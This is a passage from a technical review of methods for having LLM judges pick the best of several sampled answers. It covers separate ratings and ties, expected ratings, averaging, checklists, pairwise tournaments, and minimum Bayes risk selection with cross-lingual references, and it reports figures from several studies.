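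Landesberg's larger dataset supports the same conclusion. Adding the deliberately bad answers raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at separating the ordinary ones. Recovery therefore depends on the pool of answers, and a developer can make a judge look much better by testing it on easy comparisons. Khairi and colleagues found that sampled answers vary more in quality outside English, so separate ratings might be more useful there for avoiding very bad answers than these English results suggest.

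Some judges did much better than others. Landesberg tested five on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Correlation, all answers | Correlation within prompts | Tied pairs | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

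All five models had a higher correlation over all answers than within prompts, but the best one captured more than two thirds of the possible gain. Rating answers separately therefore does not necessarily lead to poor selection. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

### Does the judge know more than its ratings show?

A judge may give two answers the same rating of 85 because it can't distinguish their quality, or because it can but the ratings don't show the difference. To find out which, Landesberg compared the separate ratings for 7,000 pairs of answers with the verdicts a judge gave when it was given both answers at once. The results are not comparable with the 21.0% above because each choice was between two answers instead of four.

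| Method | Ties | Correct when not tied | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 75.2% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 81.1% | 61.2% |

Direct comparison nearly tripled recovery, mainly because the judge almost always made a choice. In 3,662 pairs, the separate ratings had tied although the reference scores differed. When the judge compared these answers directly, it chose one in 97.9% of the pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. It seems the judge could usually tell which answer was better, even though it had rated them equally.

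The advantage of comparisons disappeared in a stricter test with four candidates, in which the judge compared every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, recovery over 100 prompts was 26.2% from separate ratings and 12.3% from comparisons. With GPT-5, over 40 prompts, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. The samples are small, but they show that the gain from 21.1% to 61.2% may not hold in other settings.

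### What the benchmark used as ground truth

GPT-5's ratings, not the human votes Chatbot Arena is known for, determined which answer counted as best. Landesberg took the reference scores from the earlier project as given, and Landesberg and Narayan explain that GPT-5 produced them by rating every answer separately from 0 to 100. A recovery of 21.0% therefore measures how well one LLM's ratings reproduce the preferences of another.

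This makes the benchmark partly circular, because it tests separate LLM ratings against separate LLM ratings. GPT-5's ratings were much finer, with ties in only 16.1% of pairs, but they were also noisy. GPT-5 rated each answer once, at a temperature of 1.0, and another run could have given different scores. The answer with the highest reference score may be there partly by luck, so even a perfect judge would fall short of 100% recovery. GPT-5.2's lead among the five judges may also be partly due to its close relationship with GPT-5.

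It is also uncertain which model was the judge. Landesberg names GPT-5, the same version that produced the reference scores, run at a temperature of 0. But Landesberg and Narayan name GPT-4.1-nano, a much cheaper model, as the judge in their dataset, and note that GPT-5 could not be run at a temperature of 0 at the time. Sood also names GPT-4.1-nano as the judge for the public sample.

Judging by two of Landesberg's other results, the main ratings probably came from the cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano. GPT-5 reached 79.8% recovery with separate ratings in the 40-prompt test, far above 21.0%. GPT-4.1-nano, tested against reference scores from GPT-5.2, had a within-prompt correlation of 0.29, close to the 0.27 in the main experiment.

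If so, and if GPT-5 did make the direct comparisons, the rise from 21.1% to 61.2% reflects both the move from ratings to comparisons and the replacement of a weak judge by a strong one that had also supplied the reference scores. The stricter test used the same model for both methods, and comparisons did worse than ratings. The finding that a respectable overall correlation can hide poor selection doesn't depend on which model did the rating, but the evidence that direct comparison improves selection is considerably weaker.

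Landesberg and Narayan drew their prompts from the opening turns of English conversations, so the benchmark covers only English. Ratings can tie in any language, but these experiments can't show whether they tie more often in Japanese or Hindi. Testing in several languages creates another way for an overall correlation to mislead. If a model's Hindi answers are worse than its English ones and the judge rates Hindi lower, the correlation over all answers will rise even if the judge can't tell better Hindi answers from worse ones. Reporting within-prompt results separately for each language would avoid this.

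The candidates also differ from those in ordinary BoN, where all the answers come from one model with one set of instructions. Landesberg tested ordinary BoN on 24 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers from Llama 3.3 70B, and GPT-5.2 supplied the reference scores. The ratings tied in 69.4% of pairs, and recovery was 2.2%. The exact recovery figure means little with so few prompts, but the result gives no reason to think that ordinary BoN is easier.

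### The one multilingual comparison

The most direct evidence for multilingual prompts is a single sentence by Khairi and colleagues. In preliminary experiments, they tried an LLM judge instead of a reward model to score candidates for BoN. They write that it was not competitive "due to missing calibration for generating absolute scores", and afterwards they used the judge only to compare candidates.

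They published no figures for this trial, so the judge may have lost by one point or by ten. They also don't give the rating scale, the languages or the number of ties. The sentence is still reasonable evidence that one team's attempt at pointwise rating did worse than a strong reward model, because the team was arguing for generalist judges and had little reason to play down a good result. The sentence is much weaker evidence about the cause. Missing calibration could mean ties, noise or a bias towards certain candidates, and the team reports no test that would tell these apart. A different rubric or a finer scale might have changed the outcome.

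*Making, not Taking, the Best of N* (Khairi, D’souza and colleagues, 2025), written later that year by several of the same researchers, states that trained classifiers often perform better than an LLM prompted for a score, and notes that many of the top models on the RewardBench leaderboard are classifiers. But the models on the leaderboard also differ in size and training, so their rankings can't show how much a judge such as Command A loses by rating candidates separately, or whether it loses more in Japanese than in English.

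## Can separate ratings be made more comparable?

Developers can improve a judge's ratings while still having it rate each answer separately. The method that needs the least computation uses the judge's probabilities for every possible rating instead of the single number it writes. Other methods collect several ratings, break the assessment into smaller questions, or correct the ratings against trusted labels. The main tests used English prompts or didn't report results by language, so how well these methods work in Japanese or Hindi is largely unknown. Few of the tests involved choosing among several answers from the same model.

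### The expected rating

Just before a judge writes its rating, it has a probability for each number on the scale, as it does for any token. Normally the program keeps only the number that comes out. The expected rating uses all the probabilities:

U(y) = Σ k · p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability that the judge gives answer y the rating k, and the sum covers every rating on the scale. If some of the probability falls on tokens that aren't ratings, the program rescales the ratings' probabilities to add up to 1.

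In the pool of five birthday speeches with true qualities of 3.6, 4.4, 3.9, 4.1 and 2.7, rounding left four speeches tied on 4. Suppose the judge's probabilities are as follows:

| Speech | Probabilities | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 on "3", 0.6 on "4" | 4 | 3.6 |
| Second | 0.6 on "4", 0.4 on "5" | 4 | 4.4 |
| Third | 0.1 on "3", 0.9 on "4" | 4 | 3.9 |
| Fourth | 0.9 on "4", 0.1 on "5" | 4 | 4.1 |
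| Fifth | 0.3 on "2", 0.7 on "3" | 3 | 2.7 |

The second speech now wins outright. This method needs no extra calls to the judge, but it does need the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. The example favours the method, because the probabilities match the true qualities exactly.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested the method on pairs of answers for which people had marked the better one. The judge rated each answer separately from 1 to 9, and a tie counted as half right. Accuracy was:

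| Judge | Benchmark | Most likely rating | Expected rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% |

Nearly all of the gain on RewardBench comes from breaking ties. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 17% of pairs, and in those pairs the expected rating had an accuracy of 72%. For Llama, the figures were 35% and 69%.

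These judges gave their ratings without explaining them first. Asking for an explanation first concentrated the probabilities around one number, presumably because an explanation such as "the speech is warm but too long" largely determines the rating that follows. With Llama on RewardBench, asking for an explanation lowered the accuracy of the expected rating from 79.3% to 72.7%.

Picking the better of two answers is easier than picking the best of five, so ranking several answers is a closer test of Best-of-N selection. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 1,000 prompts from 22 models, had judges rate each answer separately, and compared the resulting ranking for each prompt with GPT-5-mini's. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the rank correlation rose from 0.30 for ordinary ratings on a 10-point scale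 to 0.45 for expected ratings. With Phi-4, it rose only from 0.38 to 0.42.

With Qwen3 14B, however, the correlation fell from 0.40 to −0.15, so the expected ratings ranked answers worse than chance. So a judge's written ratings can be useful even when the probabilities behind them are not, and developers have to check this for each judge. The test also measured whole rankings of answers from different models, not the quality of the top choice among samples from one model.

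*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) combined the expected rating with a 100-point scale. It measured how often a judge's separate scores for two answers conflicted with its verdict when it compared them directly. For Llama 3.1 70B, the conflict rate was 23.3% with ordinary 5-point ratings, 17.1% with expected ratings, 17.9% with the 100-point scale and 14.9% with both.

A tie in the scores counted as a conflict whenever the direct comparison had a winner, so even breaking those ties at random would have lowered the conflict rate. The new scores were more consistent but not much more accurate. On the 5-point scale, they were closer than the old scores to human-checked reference scores in 51.8% of cases for Llama and 50.3% for GPT-4o.

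### Averaging repeated ratings

A judge that samples its ratings may give the same answer a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 judges rate each answer ten times at a temperature of 0.7. Even the most stable judges gave their most common rating for an answer only 70–80% of the time.

Averaging several ratings reduces this noise. If the errors are independent, averaging k ratings divides the variance by k, so four ratings halve the typical error. Averaging also gives a finer scale, since eight ratings from 1 to 10 have 73 possible averages. If the judge writes an explanation before rating, repeated sampling also averages over different explanations, while the expected rating depends on the single explanation the judge wrote.

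*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested the averaging of ratings on about 1,750 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one correct or preferred answer and three worse ones. GPT-5.4 rated every answer from 1 to 10.

| | One rating | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Ties | 20.4% | 4.5% |
| Relative cost | 1 | 5 |

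Compute rose fivefold instead of eightfold because the judge had to process each prompt and answer only once. The first three ratings produced about 70% of the improvement.

Lail and Markham counted every tie as a failure, which exaggerates the benefit of averaging for BoN, where a program would pick one of the tied answers. If every tie had been between the right answer and one other, random picks would have raised accuracy to about 82% with one rating and 84% with eight, a gain of 2 points instead of 9.8. The true gain probably lies between those two gains. Assuming the tie rates refer to first place, averaging also increased the share of prompts where a wrong answer came first on its own, from about 8% to 14%.

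Landesberg averaged five ratings per answer on 500 of the Chatbot Arena prompts, with four candidates each. Ties for first place fell from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%, which could be due to chance with this many prompts. (The 48.4% is far above the 31.6% for the full set, so it is probably a different measure of accuracy.) A version that used fewer ratings stopped if one answer was clearly ahead after the first round and otherwise rated only the top two again. In a simulation, it reached 51.0% with an average of 7.7 ratings per prompt instead of 20.

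Averaging can't remove a judge's consistent preferences. Suppose the judge gives the first birthday speech an extra point because it is the longest. With enough ratings, the averages settle at 4.6 for the first speech and 4.4 for the second, so best-of-N always selects the wrong speech. The expected rating has the same weakness. Running a Japanese judge prompt eight times would not remove a lasting preference for candidates that slip into English.

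### Longer scales and clearer criteria

A longer scale reduces ties only if the judge uses the extra numbers, and it improves selection only if the new distinctions are right. Girrbach and colleagues compared 5-point and 10-point ratings on pairs of answers for which GPT-4 had chosen the better one. All 12 judges put more pairs in the right order on the 10-point scale, but they also put more in the wrong order.

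With each tie counted as half right, Llama 70B improved from 71% to 75%. InternLM2.5 20B stayed at 51%, so the extra distinctions it made were no better than chance.

Wang, Zhang and Choi found that going from 9 points to 99 helped even less. GPT-4o's most likely ratings tied in 20% of RewardBench pairs instead of 17%, and its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 81.7%. Landesberg rounded 0–100 ratings to 20 levels on three further datasets. Recovery didn't change on any of them, which suggests that the judges rarely gave ratings between those levels.

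*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that the best range for the rating scale varied with the judge and the dataset, but that scores based on the full set of probabilities usually beat single ratings.

Clearer instructions can improve ratings with almost no extra computation. Lail and Markham added one sentence to the judge's prompt saying what mattered for that kind of task, such as valid reasoning in mathematics. This raised accuracy with a single rating from 71.7% to 74.7%, with the largest gains in mathematics (12 points) and safety (3.3 points). When they averaged eight ratings, the sentence still added 2.1 points. Showing the judge an already scored answer to a different prompt added 1 or 2 points with single ratings and almost nothing with averages.

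### Scoring a checklist item by item

One sentence of general advice can't cover everything a particular user asked for. A checklist breaks a request into requirements that the judge assesses one at a time. For the birthday speech, these might be that it is entirely in Spanish, mentions the eightieth birthday, speaks to the grandmother directly and is short enough to read aloud at dinner. The utility score is a weighted average:

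U(y) = Σ wₖ sₖ / Σ wₖ

where sₖ is the score on requirement k and wₖ is its importance. A speech that switches to English halfway through now loses marks on a specific item, even if the judge would have overlooked the switch in an overall rating.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a large model to read several answers of varying quality, then write a weighted checklist of the ways an answer to that prompt could fail. For each item, the method averages 25 scores from the judge, each from 0 to 100. If code can check an item exactly, such as a required number of commas, the method averages the result of that check with the judge's score.

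The researchers used these scores to choose the better of two answers as training data for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On InFoBench, a test of following detailed instructions, the model scored 78.1% before this training and 84.1% after it. Training on choices made by each of two reward models gave 82.0% and 83.5%. Training on the average of 25 overall ratings from the same judge, without a checklist, gave 76.1%, so the improvement came from the checklist and not from the averaging.

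The title's claim holds less well for general conversation. On AlpacaEval, training with one of the reward models produced a much better model than training with the checklists. The experiment also measured the value of the choices only indirectly, through training, and the researchers removed all non-English conversations from the data, so it doesn't show that a checklist would pick a better Spanish speech from a pool of five than a reward model would.

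Zhang and colleagues tested Best-of-N selection with lists of criteria, but the judge saw the whole list and gave one overall score. In their separate training experiments, the judge assessed each criterion on its own, either as true or false or on a scale from 0 to 10. The 0-to-10 scores produced fewer ties than the true-or-false judgements in all eight settings, but they did not make the judge consistently more accurate.

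Checklists can also produce ties. If all four requirements for the speech count equally, a speech that is too long and one that is half in English both score three out of four. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) propose estimating quality from which criteria an answer meets, allowing for how difficult each criterion is and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. They tested this in training, where it also let them check only half the criteria with almost no loss.

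The number of assessments is a serious drawback. Assessing five speeches against four requirements takes 20 assessments, or 500 with 25 scores for each. The judge can assess all the items in one call, but then it no longer considers each one in isolation.

An answer can also satisfy the checklist and still be bad. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a model to cover more rubric items raised its coverage by 5.5 points but lowered its score on criteria written for physicians' standards by 28.1 points, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as grader. Choosing among five answers leaves far less room for this than training does, but a dull speech that satisfies every item could still beat a moving one that misses a minor item.

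### Correcting ratings with trusted labels

If people have rated a few hundred answers, a developer can fit a curve that converts the judge's ratings into predictions of human ratings. Isotonic regression, a common method, finds the best-fitting curve that never falls. This can correct a judge that is too generous, but it can't help select a better answer from the pool, because it never reverses the order of two ratings. It can even add ties, because different ratings become equal where the curve is flat.

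A correction that also uses another feature, such as length, can change the winner because it can give different scores to two answers with the same rating. When Landesberg added length to a correction fitted to the benchmark's reference scores, recovery rose by 2.6 points on average, but among pairs that didn't tie, the share ordered correctly fell by 3.7 points. Length had broken many ties without indicating which answer was better.

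A correction that never changes the winner is still useful for deciding whether the winner is good enough. Suppose that among speeches the judge rates 8, human ratings average 7.4 for Spanish and 6.1 for Hindi. A developer who wants a human rating of at least 7 could accept the Spanish speech and sample more Hindi ones. This requires human ratings in both languages, and Landesberg's English experiments didn't test it.

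They did test a related decision, when to consult a more reliable scorer. The top answer's lead over the next did not help with this decision, largely because it was almost always zero. The spread of five repeated ratings was more informative and correlated at 0.26 with the benefit of consulting the more reliable scorer.

Labels can do more for selection if the developer uses them with the judge's internal state instead of its final rating. Girrbach and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads this state just before the judge writes a number. They tested it on Qwen3 14B, the judge whose expected ratings had failed. In the ranking test with 22 models, a probe trained on preference pairs achieved a correlation of 0.46, compared with 0.40 for the judge's ordinary ratings. The pairs came from the same collection as the test prompts and were labelled with GPT-4's preferences,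 so the result might differ with human preferences in another language. A probe also requires access to the model's internals and training on preference data, which makes the judge much more like a reward model.

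## How can a judge choose by comparing candidates?

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, describe two ways for a judge to compare answers instead of rating each one separately (pointwise rating). In pairwise evaluation the judge reads two answers and picks the better one, and in listwise evaluation it reads three or more and picks the best. Neither requires the judge to keep its scores consistent across answers. However, verdicts can depend on the order of the answers or contradict one another, and some comparison methods need many calls to the judge.

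### Round robins and knockouts

In a round robin, the judge compares every pair of candidates. This takes N(N − 1)/2 calls for N candidates, so five speeches need ten. The program must then pick one winner from the ten verdicts, and *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes three ways to do this. Copeland's method ranks candidates by their wins and losses. Elo ratings, which are used in chess, change after every comparison. The Bradley–Terry formula used to train reward models can also give each candidate a score.

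A knockout takes only N − 1 = 4 calls, because each match eliminates one candidate. In *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025), the program pairs the answers at random, and if there is an odd number, one advances without a match (a bye). The judge scores both answers in a pair in one prompt, and the higher-scoring one advances. Five speeches need two matches and a bye, then one match and a bye, then a final.

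One wrong verdict can eliminate the best speech. If the judge picks the better of any two speeches 80% of the time, the best of the five wins this tournament about 58% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The loss in quality is typically smaller than this suggests, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. In Landesberg's pairwise test, accuracy was 66.3% when the reference scores were close and 94.1% when they were far apart.

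*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) splits each match into several narrower comparisons to make it more reliable. The judge compares the two answers under several prompts, each covering one aspect, such as logical soundness, and the answer with more votes advances. The judge can also reply that it has no preference, so it isn't forced to choose between two equally good answers. With eight candidates, this method beat majority voting, a reward model and a panel of yes-or-no checks in 14 of 15 combinations of task and generating model. It also beat a judge that made general comparisons with the same budget.

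The tasks were competition mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions and chess, so the results provide little direct evidence about birthday speeches. But a developer could easily add an aspect such as "stays in Spanish throughout", though each added aspect requires more calls. With five aspects and both orders of each pair, a knockout among five speeches takes 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 calls.

### Order effects and circular verdicts

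Position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, is particularly strong when the two answers are similar in quality. As in the Arena-Hard procedure, Guan and Du ask the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. If the judge chooses the same answer both times, that answer gets the vote. If the two verdicts conflict, the program picks an answer at random.

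Asking the judge in both orders, and choosing at random when its two verdicts disagree, is on average no more accurate than asking once in a random order. Suppose the judge picks the better answer 90% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Both methods are then right 70% of the time, the average of the two accuracies, because a random choice after a disagreement is right half the time.

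The second call is worth making if the program uses disagreement between the two calls, for example by giving each answer half a win in a round robin. Otherwise, shuffling the answers is enough to stop the bias from consistently helping one candidate. With a fixed order that always put the greedy answer first, a judge that prefers first answers would keep choosing it.

Verdicts can also form a cycle. Suppose the judge prefers the second speech to the fourth, the fourth to the third, and the third to the second. Researchers call such verdicts intransitive. If all three also beat the first and fifth speeches, a round robin ends in a three-way tie, with three wins each. A knockout does produce a winner, but if these three are the last ones left, the speech that gets the bye wins.

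A round robin can resolve the circle if the judge also indicates how strongly it prefers one answer to the other. For example, it might give the second speech a 90% chance of being better than the fourth, the fourth a 60% chance against the third, and the third a 55% chance against the second. Adding up each speech's chances against the other two gives 1.35 for the second, 0.95 for the third and 0.70 for the fourth, so the second speech wins.

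*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested graded preferences of this kind in a round robin of 20 language models, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and the Bradley–Terry model to combine the verdicts. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.854 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.844 when each verdict counted only as a win or a loss. The gain is small, and it comes from ranking whole models over many prompts, so it doesn't show how often a judge has circular preferences among five answers to one prompt. The paper also proposes a Swiss-style tournament to avoid comparing all 190 pairs of models, but five candidates form only ten pairs.

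### Minimum Bayes Risk selection

Bertsch, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *It's MBR All the Way Down*, describe MBR selection as choosing the output with the lowest expected error, in contrast to the one with the highest probability. The program estimates that error by comparing each candidate with the others. Khairi and colleagues write the rule as

ŷ = argmin Σ L(y, y′), over all y′ in Yₕ, with the sum over all y in Yₑ

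Here Yₕ (the hypothesis set) contains the answers that can win, and Yₑ (the evidence set) contains the answers they are compared with. L is a loss, which is low when candidate y′ does well against y. In ordinary MBR both sets are simply the candidate pool. A judge normally gives good answers high numbers, so it is easier to think of the same rule as a utility score to maximise:

U(y′) = average of u(y′, y), over all y in Yₑ

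where u(y′, y) is the judge's rating of y′ when y is the reference. For N candidates this takes N² calls, so 25 for five speeches. Five of those calls compare a speech with itself, and a program that skips them makes 20.

Suppose the judge gives whole-number ratings from 1 to 10. Each row of the table below is a candidate speech, and each column is the speech that serves as the reference:

| Candidate | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Ref. 5 | Average |
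|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | – | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7.50 |
| Second | 9 | – | 8 | 9 | 8 | **8.50** |
| Third | 8 | 7 | – | 8 | 8 | 7.75 |
| Fourth | 8 | 8 | 8 | – | 8 | 8.00 |
| Fifth | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 | – | 5.50 |

The second speech wins. In the last column, where the fifth speech is the reference, the other four all score 8. The averages separate them because speeches that tie against one reference may score differently against another.

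### What the judge actually does in a "comparison"

Khairi and colleagues describe their judge as making pairwise comparisons, but in the prompt they published for X-MBR, the multilingual extension of the method, they ask it to rate one candidate rather than pick the better of two answers. They give it the user's question, a reference answer and the candidate, and ask for a short explanation followed by a rating from 1 to 10. They use the same selection rule for ordinary MBR, so the judge probably worked in much the same way there.

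This is close to the pointwise rating that failed in the preliminary trial, with two changes. One is the reference, which the prompt includes each time so that the judge rates all four speeches against the same standard. If the judge is unusually strict with that reference, all four speeches lose marks together, so the effect cancels out when they are compared.

The other change is that each candidate's score is the average of several ratings instead of a single rating, which breaks ties and reduces noise. Khairi and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately, so their results don't show how much of MBR's improvement came from having a reference.

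The format also avoids the usual form of position bias. The prompt has labelled places for the reference and the candidate, and each of the five speeches appears in both, so all five get any advantage that comes from the candidate's place.

However, the prompt describes the reference to the judge as "the best possible answer provided by a human expert", when it is another sample from the same model. It also states that a good answer should share the reference's content and style, so a brilliant speech could lose marks for differing from a mediocre reference. The method rewards both quality and similarity, which helps explain why MBR tends to favour typical answers. This does little harm when most of the candidates are good, but when most are bad, the judge is mostly comparing them with bad references.

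### The English precedent

Wu, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had already tested this on English prompts in *Better Instruction-Following Through Minimum Bayes Risk*. Their starting point was that LLM judges agree better with people when the judges have a human-written reference answer. A user's new question has no such reference, so they used the other samples instead.

Five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters each generated 30 samples per prompt. The main judge was Prometheus-2-7B, a small specialised judge that can rate an answer from 1 to 5 with or without a reference, so the same judge could be used for both best-of-N and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) selection. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o compares each chosen answer with one from GPT-4, best-of-N raised the average win rate by 1.7 points over greedy decoding and MBR raised it by 3.6.

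They repeated the comparison with more judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations that GPT-4o grades from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain over greedy decoding:

| Judge | Kind | BoN (no reference) | MBR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus-2-7B | Specialised | +0.13 | +0.28 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | Specialised | +0.24 | +0.39 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Specialised | −0.01 | +0.22 |
| JudgeLM-33B | Specialised | +0.01 | +0.31 |
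| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Generalist | +0.10 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | Generalist | +0.06 | +0.41 |

MBR did better with every judge. The last row is the most relevant to the multilingual question, because Llama-3-70B-Instruct is a general-purpose model with no special training as a judge. Its separate ratings were almost useless for selection, but with MBR it produced the largest gain of all. Khairi and colleagues reported the same pattern for Command A in one sentence, without figures.

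Wu, Fernandes and colleagues suggest two explanations. The judges may be poor at rating without a reference, or averaging over many references may smooth out their mistakes. This comparison can't show which is right, because BoN used one rating per candidate and MBR used about 30, which is roughly 900 calls per prompt instead of 30. A fairer test would average 30 separate ratings for each BoN candidate. If averaging explains most of the difference, a developer could use fewer ratings and skip the references.

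The gains were largest for writing tasks, including creative and technical writing, and smaller for mathematics and code. Judges that write out their ratings have an advantage over classifier reward models, which can't do this kind of selection because they score one answer at a time and can't take a reference as input.

### References in another language

X-MBR adds references from a language in which the generating model is presumably stronger. For a Spanish prompt, the program gives the model the same prompt, untranslated, with an instruction to respond only in English, and samples M extra answers. These answers join the evidence set but not the hypothesis set, so they help to rate the Spanish speeches and can't be selected themselves. The judge's prompt states that the reference may be in another language and that the candidate doesn't have to match it.

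With N = 5 and M = 3, this takes N × (N + M) = 40 calls to the judge and three extra answers from the generating model. Khairi and colleagues expected the judge to choose better with better references, even foreign ones. To test this, they kept the candidates the same and varied only the three extra references. The table shows win rate gains over greedy decoding, in points, on 250 development prompts per language:

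| Prompts | No extra references | Same language | English | Chinese | Random languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, both models | +7.2 | +10.6 | – | +17.6 | +8.8 |
| Other languages, Aya | +8.1 | +13.3 | +15.9 | +12.6 | +11.5 |
| Other languages, Qwen | +8.1 | +6.1 | +9.9 | +8.4 | +7.5 |
| Other languages, both models | +8.1 | +9.7 | +12.9 | +10.5 | +9.5 |

For non-English prompts, adding three English references raised the gain from 8.1 to 12.9 points. Adding three in the prompt's own language raised it only to 9.7, so most of the improvement didn't come from having more references. References in random languages gave 9.5, so a reference doesn't help merely because it is in another language. Khairi and colleagues conclude that the references have to be in a dominant language, one the model knows especially well.

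The evidence for this is suggestive. Both models show the 3.2-point lead over same-language references, but it could still be partly luck, because each average outside English has a standard error of at least about 1.7 points. The English row fits the explanation less well. Chinese references helped with English prompts far more than extra English ones did (17.6 against 10.6), although there is no obvious reason why these models' Chinese answers should be better than their English ones. Chance may have inflated the Chinese result, since that row covers only one language and two models and its standard error is about 4 points.

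English references could also mislead the judge. Suppose the three English speeches are all short and funny. The fourth speech in the pool above is also short and funny and gets 9 against each of them, while the warmer second speech gets 8. Over all seven references, the fourth averages 8.43 and the second 8.29, so the fourth wins. If Spanish-speaking families would prefer the warmer speech, the English references have made the choice worse. The ablation measured average win rates, which could hide such losses on culturally specific prompts.

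### One call for all the candidates

Checklisted One-Pass Selection (CHOPS) calls the judge only once, with a prompt containing the user's request and all five answers. The judge writes a checklist of questions specific to that request, uses it to compare the answers, and then gives the number of the best one.

Khairi and colleagues wrote these instructions in English for every language. The instructions include giving importance to factual accuracy and, where relevant, taking the language and culture into account. CHOPS produces no ratings, so it doesn't require calibrating a scale or breaking ties. Its single verdict doesn't show whether the judge would have chosen differently with the answers in another order. Rerunning it with the answers shuffled would test this, and five runs would take only five calls.

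An ablation removed the checklist and simply had the judge pick the best answer. The gains over greedy decoding were:

| Prompts | Without checklist | With checklist |
|---|---|---|
| English | +9.0 | +6.8 |
| Other languages | +5.3 | +7.1 |

The checklist raised the result by 1.8 points in languages other than English and lowered it by 2.2 in English. With the same standard errors as before, either difference could be due to chance, so the figures don't justify Khairi and colleagues' claim that the checklist is essential, especially outside English. On mathematics problems, where the standard for a good answer is obvious, the checklist made almost no difference.

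A checklist may help more outside English, because writing down what a Japanese cover letter needs could lead the judge to use knowledge it otherwise wouldn't. But the judge reads all the candidates before it writes the checklist, so it may write one that suits the candidate it would have chosen anyway. Having it write the checklist before it reads any candidates would avoid this but would require a second call.

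Choosing from a list in a single step seems to be hard for small models. In *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026) used a similar prompt, without a checklist, on competition mathematics. A 1.7-billion-parameter model solved 45.4% of the AIME 2024 problems with a single answer. This rose only to 48.8% when the same model chose among eight of its answers, but to 65.8% when an 8-billion-parameter model chose. A perfect selector would have reached 70.0%.

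Training closed most of the gap. The 1.7-billion-parameter selector reached 65.0% after reinforcement learning on selection problems with known answers. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge that can run code to check answers, and it reached 96% of Claude Opus 4's listwise score on RewardBench 2. Both are specialised judges, and much of their training used problems with checkable answers. Khairi and colleagues report that, in preliminary trials with the specialised judge M-Prometheus, they needed a larger generative model to improve on the base model's answers.

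### What the calls cost

The number of calls is only a rough guide to cost, because a CHOPS call is much longer than a single rating. A better guide is how many answers the judge has to read in total, counting an answer again each time it appears in a prompt:

| Method, with N = 5 | Judge calls | Answers read |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 5 | 5 |
| Knockout, one order | 4 | 8 |
| Round robin, one order | 10 | 20 |
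| Judge MBR | 25 | 50 |
| X-MBR with three extra references | 40 | 80 |
| CHOPS | 1 | 5 |

Asking about each pair in both orders doubles the figures for the knockout and the round robin. By this measure, CHOPS processes no more text than separate ratings do, and X-MBR processes 16 times as much. The calls within MBR and X-MBR don't depend on one another, so a provider with enough hardware can run them all at once, and the user doesn't have to wait 40 times as long. In a knockout, each round can start only after the previous one finishes.

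X-MBR would have to choose considerably better than CHOPS to be worth this. The two performed similarly on the final test prompts, which also allow a comparison with reward models, and Khairi and colleagues suggest that CHOPS may be more attractive in practice.

### Choosing by similarity, without a judge

MBR doesn't have to use a judge. If the program measures how similar two answers are, the rule picks the answer that most resembles the others. For multiple-choice questions this is the same as majority voting. Khairi and colleagues tried a simple version that compares the sets of neighbouring token pairs in two answers:

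similarity = pairs found in both answers / pairs found in either answer

This method needs no model calls. In English it gained 5.6 points over greedy decoding, close to the 7.2 gained by ordinary MBR with a judge. In the other six languages, it was about level with greedy decoding, while MBR with a judge gained 8.1 points. Khairi and colleagues suspect this is because quality varies more outside English, and similarity to the rest of the pool is a poor sign of quality when much of the pool is bad.

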